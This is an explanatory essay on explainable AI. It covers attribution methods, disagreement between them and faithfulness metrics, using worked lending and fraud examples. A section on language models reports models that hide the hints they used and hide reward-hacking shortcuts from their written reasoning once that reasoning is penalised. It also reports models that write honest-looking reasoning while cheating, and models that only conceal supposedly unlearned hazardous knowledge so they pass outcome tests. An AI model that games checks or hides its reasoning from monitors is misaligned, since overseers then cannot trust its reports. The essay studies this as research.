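A tool's average accuracy does little to help someone whose case it got wrong. Suppose a hospital's trial has shown that its diagnostic tool is correct for 95% of patients. A patient who doubts their diagnosis still needs to know whether they are among the other 5%, and they can't learn that from the trial.

Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS questionnaires seem to be common and have sometimes determined bail decisions. If each of 130 answers independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, about 73% of questionnaires contain at least one. A validation study would include these mistakes in its overall error rate, but a defendant needs to find the mistake in their own form and show that it changed the result.

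Supporters of outcome testing could reply that people can appeal without an explanation. A patient can ask another doctor to reread the scan, and a bank can have an employee review the application afresh. This often works, and it avoids the risk that a misleading heatmap will misdirect the appeal. But the second doctor may defer to the machine, and the applicant may not know which facts to dispute. A copy of the input data would help more than any ranking of features, because it would reveal a typing error. Either a readable rule or a rerun of the model with the corrected entry would then show whether the error mattered, and the rerun requires no insight into how the model works.

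People need to be able to contest decisions, which is a good reason not to rely on outcome tests alone. This need supports interpretable models, access to records and exact counterfactuals more than it supports post-hoc explanations in general. Whether the law entitles people to any of these is a separate question.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Large language models are the hardest case for Rudin's side. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, write that interpretable models are preferable when feasible, but that no interpretable design is known for large language models, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Outcome testing is also harder because a model that writes contracts, software and medical advice has no single outcome to check.

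Unlike image classifiers, language models can give a written account of their reasoning, and many now produce a long one before they answer. This text can be part of how the model reaches the answer, because each new word depends on the words before it, whereas a heatmap is computed afterwards. But the model may also rely on processing that never appears in the text.

Researchers at Anthropic measured one form of this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer B, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint in cases where it changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models are old now, but the design is still useful because the researchers added the hint themselves and so knew one true cause of the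 answer.

Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage highlighted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

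Anyone who had judged this model by its reasoning alone would have thought its behaviour was improving. Suppose that one solution in five uses a shortcut and that honest solutions never mention any. A solution whose reasoning mentions no shortcut would have had about a 3% chance of hiding one at the start of the run and about an 8% chance by the end. An admission is still good evidence that the model took a shortcut, but the lack of one has become weaker evidence that it didn't. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

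Less direct pressure may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The open models they used still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible reading is that the penalty kept the text looking normal while the behaviour changed.

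A language model's reasoning changes with its training, which guidelines for classifiers don't address. LIME, by contrast, doesn't change when people complain about its output. If a developer followed the familiar advice to ask users which explanations they prefer, and then trained the model to write those, the model could learn to leave out whatever users disliked. The advice to test faithfulness still applies, but a test result would hold only for the version of the model tested. Cheng adds that one earlier Google model was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

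Models may also be writing out less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. According to a one-line summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic found that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing runs automatically. If so, even a model trained to be perfectly candid would give incomplete explanations.

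### Reading single neurons

The other way to explain a language model is to look inside it. For years most researchers thought they could not do this by studying single neurons, the small units that carry out much of the computation, because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to the simpler features that sparse autoencoders extract. They are then studying a second model that approximates the first, which is a drawback Rudin would recognise.

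Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this detour was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped make the original case against single neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, Cammarata now says that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. The essay counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately in the open language model Qwen3-32B, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

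Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis and explains how much the figure depends on judgement. Someone has to decide how much weak activity to count and what "one job" means. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting that as one job is reasonable, but a stricter reader could count it as two.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has one function if we count its effects on the output, but two if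 we count the facts it serves. The 90% and the 1% therefore measure different things, and a guideline requiring "interpretable neurons" would have to specify which measure applies.

Understanding each neuron is also a long way from understanding a decision, because a person who can't make sense of a weighted sum with a thousand inputs won't do better when each input has a clear label. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each word fragment and switched off the rest. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of one model's layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. Within Google's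 Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

Other experts doubt that much has changed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right if one counts neurons that someone could label and the other counts computations that someone can explain.

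### Checks on claims about internals

A neuron's label, like any other explanation, can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers have begun to use tests that could expose bad labels. Tigges and colleagues test whether a description lets someone recognise the texts that activate a neuron, predict how strongly it will respond and write new texts that activate it. They also use random directions in the model's activity as a comparison, much as Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing heatmaps with random ones. Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see what changed. The neurons involved in a fact mostly represented related concepts, but many of them usually had to be changed before the model got the fact wrong, so an explanation that credited a fact to one neuron would usually be wrong.

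The shared benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods on two tasks, finding the parts of a network that carry out a computation and finding where the network stores a particular intermediate result. On the second task, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that a computation can be traced with as few plain neurons as sparse autoencoder features. These results support the advice that anyone who proposes a more elaborate method should first show that it beats plain neurons.

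Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. As in London's argument, the classifier is the better choice for someone who only wants to catch harmful text, even if nobody can explain it.

The same study also used internal analysis to examine a problem that outcome tests would miss. Developers sometimes train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it fails questions about it. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. A model treated this way could pass the outcome test and still contain the knowledge.

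## Whether methods that answer different questions can be compared

An organisation that keeps a black-box model and wants to explain its outputs must choose an explanation method. A guideline could recommend one if researchers had compared the methods fairly, but fair comparison is hard even for a model simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a lender gives applicants 3 points for each year in their current job and 1 point for each £1,000 of savings, and approves anyone with at least 15 points. An applicant with four years in the job and £1,000 in savings scores 13, so the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant has five years and £6,000, and scores 21. Three common methods explain the refusal differently.

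| Method | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | How many points does one more unit of each feature add? | Years in the job matter more (3 against 1) |
| Shapley values, relative to the average applicant | What accounts for the 8-point gap from the average? | Savings matter more (−5 against −3) |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have led to approval? | £2,000 more in savings, or eight more months in the job |

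All three answers are correct. An experiment that declared one of them the winner would only show which question the experimenter had in mind.

The answers also depend on choices that users rarely see. If the lender records employment in months, each month adds a quarter of a point, which is less than each thousand pounds of savings adds, so the sensitivity method ranks savings first. The Shapley values don't change with the units because they are measured in points, but they do depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the average *approved* applicant, with nine years in the job and £7,000 in savings, the values are −15 for the job and −6 for savings, so the job ranks first. With a baseline of zero they are +12 and +1, and nothing seems to count against the applicant. The "smallest" counterfactual can also change with the units, because two-thirds of a year is a smaller number than £2,000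 counted in thousands (0.67 against 2), but the same period counted in months is a larger one (8 against 2).

This matters little for a model this simple, because someone who knows the baseline can divide the job's −3 points by the one-year gap to recover the weight of 3, then work out the other answers. With a neural network, there is usually no way to convert one answer into another.

### How often methods disagree

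Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared.

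The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four measure the share of the top few features that two explanations have in common, counting either all shared features or only those that match in rank, in sign, or in both. The other two compare the order of any features the user selects. In the lending example, the sensitivity scores and Shapley values have the same top two features but give them different ranks and signs. The two explanations would therefore disagree severely by these measures, even though both are correct.

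Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But two other methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

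Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement. The researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations settled, and for the criminal records they calculated the Shapley values exactly. The results on the tabular data suggest that much of the disagreement may instead come from comparing different quantities. Plain gradients, which measure sensitivity, agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The two pairs agreed poorly with each other. In the lending example, the first pair would give 3 and 1, and the second, from a baseline of zero, would give 12 and 1.

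Practitioners had no good way to settle these conflicts. In a separate online study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared. People often chose a method because of its theory or publication date, because its explanation matched their intuition, or because they associated it with tabular data. The paper's best-known figure, that 86% resolved disagreements arbitrarily or did not know how, comes from the 14 participants who had faced the problem at work, too few for a reliable percentage. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used metrics. The result does fit the finding by Moshkovitz and colleagues that many practitioners don't know how to check an explanation.

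More recent studies still find disagreement. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME explanations of a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. LIME reported local weights and SHAP reported differences from other applicants, so the methods differed in much the same way as the first two rows of the lending table. The researchers also ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50, which may have added to the disagreement.

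### Different questions, different settings and error

Two explanations can disagree because they answer different questions, they use different settings, or at least one of them is wrong. A guideline needs to distinguish these cases because they call for different responses.

It can be hard to tell that two methods answer different questions when their outputs look alike. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that contains the term 3*x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A method that considers *x*₁ alone and averages over *x*₂ gives *x*₁ a score of zero, because the effects for the two values of *x*₂ cancel. A method that measures what is lost by removing *x*₁ when all other features are known gives *x*₁ the full 3*x*₁*x*₂. GRANITE searches for groups of cases in which such methods agree. Here it would split the data by *x*₂, and both methods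 would then give 3*x*₁ in one group and −3*x*₁ in the other.

This is a useful way to find out why two methods differ. Herbinger and colleagues trace disagreement to how methods treat correlated features and such combinations of features. But the lending model has no such combinations, and its sensitivity scores and Shapley values would differ even if its features were completely independent. GRANITE compares methods that measure the effect of removing features, so its account does not cover sensitivity scores.

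The question a method answers also depends on the model it explains. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) studied models trained on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different feature attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but those of tree-based models differed from those of other types.

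Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes that the baseline can strongly affect a single method's result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier work in which changing the baseline from zero to the average could reverse the sign of most features' Integrated Gradients attributions, even with the same model and input. The paper argues that this is correct behaviour as long as the researcher states the baseline and does not present the result as the only possible one. That seems right, since an applicant could reasonably ask "Why did I score less than the average applicant?" or "Why did I score less than those you approved?", and each question calls for a different baseline.

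Not every setting has a large effect. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that users usually leave the choice between interventional and observational SHAP to the software's default. It built predictors from each version's explanations on two datasets, and they performed almost identically (0.814 against 0.813, and 0.857 against 0.859). The two versions can still give different reasons for the same refusal, so these scores don't show that users can ignore the choice.

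An error is a failure to answer the question that the method was supposed to answer. If software reports −4 for the applicant's savings instead of −5 because it sampled too few combinations, the result is wrong whatever the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes treating a difference between two methods as a substantive disagreement only if it remains after checks for other causes. An analyst first confirms that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their baselines and their treatment of missing features, and finally reruns each method with more computation to measure its approximation error. This protocol takes little effort, but few of the practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues described anything like it.

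Feature rankings can be unstable even when they are calculated perfectly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and savings carry almost the same information, one good model may rely on income and an equally good one on savings. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change when a lender's retraining switches from one to the other, and a ranking that never changes will be wrong about one of them. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

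### An impossibility theorem and its limits

A method with attractive mathematical properties may not answer the user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods are "complete", meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

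Suppose a model's only feature is years in the job, and it predicts a 70% chance of repayment for an applicant with four years, and 50% on average. Completeness fixes the feature's score at +20 percentage points, the difference between the two predictions. The score would be the same whether a fifth year raised the prediction to 75% or lowered it to 65%, so an applicant who wants to know the effect of another year can't learn it from the score.

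The theorem extends this to models with many features. Imagine a user who sees only a feature's score and has to say whether the output rises or falls when that feature increases slightly. For any rule the user might follow,

$$P(\text{answers “rises”} \mid \text{rises}) + P(\text{answers “falls”} \mid \text{falls}) \le 1$$

where each probability is for the model on which the rule does worst. Tossing a coin also achieves a total of 1. The same limit applies to judging whether a feature has any local effect, so a score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference, concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

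The result depends on two main conditions. The baseline must include cases outside the small range the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be flexible enough to behave differently inside and outside that range. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but weighted sums like the lender's do not.

A worst-case result may not apply to ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this limitation with experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded the model's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

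The theorem is about what users can infer from one method's scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misreads it as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable. The theorem doesn't make SHAP wrong about the gap from the average, and users still have several ways to answer the local question. Gradients work for extremely small changes. For larger ones, a user who can define the question can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the effects they define as significant, with no false alarms. A lender that wants to know whether more savings would help an applicant can enter a higher figure and look at the result.

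*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to more methods. It considers all models of a given type that make the same prediction for a case, and examines whether an explanation rules out any pattern of predictions on other cases. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, a SHAP explanation rules out no pattern on any finite sample. The same explanation becomes informative if the user knows that the tree's depth is limited.

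An applicant can learn much more from a counterfactual if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one. A statement that £2,000 more would have led to approval gives the model's decision at only one point. If the software also guarantees that no smaller change would have worked, the applicant learns that every closer point leads to refusal, which is informative even for very complex models. But practical software usually searches for a nearby counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

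Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative only if it rules out some patterns, not if it just makes them less likely. This is stricter than most practical uses need, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging. They advise telling recipients how simple or stable the model is along with the explanation. A bank can do this more easily with a shallow tree than with a large neural network, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for simple models.

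### Running several methods and combining them

Since methods disagree, guidelines such as *XAIR* recommend using more than one. This is reasonable if the results stay separate. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that because methods measure different things, testing with one cannot show that a model's explanations are stable in general. In its experiments, stability varied by only 1.3% between methods for one image network but fell by 17.3% for another. A team that tested the second network with a single method could have reached the wrong conclusion about its stability.

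Averaging is much harder to justify. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a fairness metric, scales each method's scores so that their absolute values sum to 1, then takes a weighted average. In the lending example, the sensitivity scores become 0.75 for the job and 0.25 for savings, and the Shapley values become −0.375 and −0.625. With equal weights, the averages are about +0.19 and −0.19. These averages seem to mean that the applicant's job helped and their savings hurt by the same amount, which answers none of the three questions. If the lender records employment in months, the averages become about −0.09 and +0.09, so both signs reverse although nothing about the applicant or the model has changed.

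Pratama and Tseng reached a similar conclusion about their own system, which averaged SHAP and LIME scores and kept the top four features. They describe the combined ranking as "not the consensus of anything" and suggest reporting an unranked list of the features placed near the top by both methods, or by at least one. This is safer, but it can leave out information people need. For the refused applicant, the list would contain "job and savings", which are the only features in the model.

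Averaging makes sense when the results are repeated estimates of the same quantity. If LIME's random sampling gives slightly different weights each time, the average of 20 runs with identical settings is a better estimate than a single run. Averaging does not remove an error that all the runs share, such as a poor choice of settings. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025), which combines explanations across several models, leaves out LIME and SHAP on the grounds that they are unstable enough to damage the combination. An average over several models also does not explain the one that made the decision.

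One can also select from several results without averaging them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a system that collects counterfactuals from several methods and discards any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. For the refused applicant, it would discard "save £3,000 more" because £2,000 is enough. It might keep both saving £2,000 and waiting eight months, since some people find it easier to save and others to wait. This works because every candidate answers the same question and the criteria are explicit.

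Agreement between methods deserves the same caution as disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns that methods can agree and all be wrong, and several methods may assign importance to the same suppressor variable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) deliberately trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them, and lets the developer adjust the amount of disagreement. This might produce a simpler model that is easier to explain, but higher agreement alone would not prove it.

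### Comparisons that remain valid

Methods can still be compared fairly when they have the same target, user and task. The simplest case is two programs that estimate the same Shapley values from the same baseline. For the refused applicant, the correct values are −5 and −3, and the program that gets closer to them with less computation is better.

Methods that answer different questions can also be compared by how well they perform a specific task. Bilodeau and colleagues used the methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the model's output, then checked the predictions by running the model. Their result is a good reason not to use SHAP scores alone to advise people on what to change. They did not test how well the methods explain why an output differs from the average, so their result doesn't support preferring gradients for that purpose.

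Comparing methods on a common task can still be unfair. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* had to smooth SHAP and LIME scores into curves to compare them with methods that produce curves directly. To check that the smoothing alone did not account for the results, it applied the same step to the model's own predictions without any explanation, and this scored lower than every explanation method. Presentation can also distort a comparison. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 people chose between image explanations from three methods. In pilot tests, the methods' different graphical styles confused participants, so the organiser redrew all the explanations in one style. The survey could then compare people's preferences, but not the explanations' faithfulness.

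Which method is better can depend on the task, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the applicant wants to get the loan with the least extra saving, the counterfactual is more useful than the Shapley values, because it shows that £2,000 is enough, whereas closing the gap to average savings would take £5,000. If a manager wants to know why this applicant scored 8 points below average, the Shapley values are more useful, because they account for all 8 points and the extra £2,000 accounts for only 2.

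## Whether the quality of an explanation can be measured

The lender's points formula has only two features, so anyone can work out the correct Shapley values for the refused applicant and check a program's output against them. Nobody can do this for a neural network that recognises birds. A hand-drawn outline of the bird can't serve as the correct answer, because the network may have relied on the branch. For this reason, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the right answer for real images "fundamentally ill-defined".

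Most faithfulness metrics are variants of the removal test, in which the evaluator removes the features an explanation names, or keeps only those, and measures how the model's output changes. The same explanation can score well on one variant and poorly on another.

### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Two common metrics apply to explanations that simply list the important features. Let *s(x)* be the score that the model gives to the output in question, *R* the listed features, *x*ᴿ the input with only those features kept, and *x*∖ᴿ the input without them. Then

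$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

An explanation scores well when the features it lists nearly reproduce the output on their own (low sufficiency) and removing them lowers the output (high comprehensiveness).

Infidelity applies to feature attributions. The evaluator subtracts a random change *I* from the input, uses the attribution scores φ to predict how far the output will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall:

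$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

This is an average squared error, so zero is perfect.

A bank's fraud model might score payments by the formula 0.6 × max(*a*, *b*) + 0.4 × *c*, where *a* is 1 if the device is new, *b* is 1 if the country is new, and *c* is 1 if the amount is unusually large. A payment with all three features scores 1. One explanation for this score is the new device, and another is the large amount. To test these explanations, the bank removes features by setting them to 0.

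| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Large amount | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The new device is the better explanation by sufficiency and the worse one by comprehensiveness, and both results are correct. A new device alone produces most of the score, but removing it does not change the score because the new country has the same effect.

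Insertion and deletion are related metrics for explanations that rank features. The evaluator restores the features (insertion) or removes them (deletion) one at a time, starting with the most important, and measures the area under the curve of the model's scores. These metrics conflict here too, with the ranking "device, amount, country" scoring better on insertion and "amount, device, country" scoring better on deletion.

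Even a single metric can reverse its ranking of two explanations when the evaluator changes the test. The Shapley values for the payment are 0.3 for the device, 0.3 for the country and 0.4 for the amount, while an alternative explanation assigns them 0, 0 and 0.4. If the bank removes one feature at a time, the alternative has an infidelity of 0, compared with 0.06 for the Shapley values. If the bank adds a fourth test that removes device and country together, the alternative's infidelity rises to 0.09 and that of the Shapley values falls to 0.045.

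*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can all conflict at once. The paper constructs one model, one input and three explanations, and each explanation ranks first on a different metric.

### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

Removing features can create inputs unlike any in the model's training data. If an evaluator covers a bird's beak with a black square and the score for "bird" falls, the beak may have mattered, or the square itself may have disrupted the network. An explanation method could then be rated highly for highlighting the places where a square is most disruptive.

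In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested these metrics on decision trees, whose reasoning is easy to follow. They used two sets of 52,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. Blacking out a shape left an ordinary-looking picture in the set with black backgrounds, but a visible hole in the set with textured backgrounds. For each prediction, the "perfect" explanation consisted of the pixels the tree had checked, weighted by how much each check had helped separate the training cases.

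| Metric | Perfect score | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The large changes in three of the four metrics are good evidence that unfamiliar inputs distort the results. The fact that the explanations did not score perfectly is weaker evidence against the metrics. The explanations list the right pixels, but the weights they give those pixels come from the tree's training and need not predict how the output changes for a given image, which is what faithfulness correlation and infidelity test. Region perturbation measures the average fall in the output, so even an ideal explanation may not reach 1, just as no single feature in the fraud example can score above 0.4 on comprehensiveness.

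One remedy is to train the model on altered inputs. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trained language models on each text together with a copy that kept a random 5% to 50% of its words. The models became much more robust to missing words, although the researchers could not guarantee that this removed the problem entirely. The remedy is of little use to a bank whose model is already in service, because retraining produces a different model, which may need different explanations.

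Evaluators also have to remove comparable amounts of information for each explanation method they compare. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some methods concentrate their scores on a few words while others spread them widely. A test that removes words in proportion to their scores can therefore erase much more text for one method than for another, which makes the comparison unfair unless the evaluator corrects for it. Such corrections also need testing. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) found that ROAD, an earlier attempt at a more consistent removal test, did no better than simple baselines on a wider range of models and datasets.

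### Randomisation tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used two tests that can identify some wrong explanations even when the correct one is unknown. In the first, they replaced a trained network's settings with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmap at each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the false labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network. If a heatmap stays the same in these tests, it can't be showing what the network learned.

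Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its scores lost any relation to the original almost as soon as randomisation began, but the shape of the bird stayed visible for many more steps, so someone judging by eye could have accepted a heatmap from a largely random network.

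Later work weakened the case against Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, heatmaps of almost any network may outline it. The researchers therefore made pictures with several objects, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these pictures.

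Passing a randomisation test proves little about the quality of an explanation. A method that turned the network's settings into a meaningless pattern would also pass, because the pattern would change with every randomisation. Still, running the tests on the kind of images a team uses takes little effort and can catch a method whose output doesn't depend on the model.

### Benchmarks with built-in answers

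Researchers can also create data for which they know the correct explanation in advance. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built sets of 40,000 small images, each containing T-shaped or L-shaped blocks like those in Tetris. The networks had to solve four kinds of problem. In the easiest, they had to distinguish a T in one corner from an L in the opposite corner. In a harder one, the shapes could appear anywhere and at any of four rotations. The backgrounds were random noise, smoothed noise or photographs. A perfect heatmap would highlight only the pixels of the blocks.

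The researchers tested sixteen explanation methods on three types of network and compared them with edge detectors. No method was best overall. When the blocks could move and the background was smoothed noise, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods. Most methods also did worse with smoothed noise than with plain noise. This fits the theory of suppressor variables, because in smoothed noise the pixels around a block carry information about the noise on top of it.

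XAI-TRIS counts such background pixels as wrong even if the network uses them, because it defines the right answer by how the researchers made the data. The edge detector's success casts doubt on the benchmark as well as the methods, because the detector uses no information about the network. A good score can therefore reflect how easy the blocks are to see.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the right answer by the model's behaviour instead. They start from FunnyBirds, an earlier set of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. To measure how much the wings matter, they delete the wings, fill in the background behind them, and record how far the model's score falls. The training images include birds with missing parts, so an image of a wingless bird resembles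 those the model was trained on.

They extended this design to black-and-white silhouettes, to time series made by tracing each bird's outline, and to a table with three numerical features. Their main measure of agreement with the right answer, on which 1 is perfect, gave these results for nine methods:

| Data | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | 0.38 (Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT) | 0.29 (LIME) |
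| Time series | 0.52 (RISE, which hides random parts of the input) | 0.01 (KernelSHAP) |
| Table | 0.98 (gradient) | 0.56 (LIME) |

Which method ranks best depends on how the researchers defined and measured success. On the tabular data, they defined a feature's true importance as the change in the output when that feature drops by one small step. A gradient measures almost exactly that, so its near-perfect score is unsurprising. On the silhouettes, LIME came last on the main measure but first on another, which tests whether important pixels receive higher scores than randomly chosen ones. LIME scored 0.93 on that measure, while the three gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. LIME had first divided each picture into regions, which helped it separate the bird from the background, but it did not assign the right importance to the parts. Two measures can therefore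 produce opposite rankings even when the right answer is known.

Deleting one part at a time also has the weakness seen in the fraud model example. By this definition, the new device and the new country each have a true importance of zero, although together they account for 0.6 of the score.

Benchmarks like these can help check the metrics people use when they have no right answer to compare against. *AttributionLab* (2023) ranked eight methods against a built-in answer and then by common metrics. Integrated Gradients came first on both the insertion and deletion metrics but seventh against the built-in answer.

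### From synthetic data to real models

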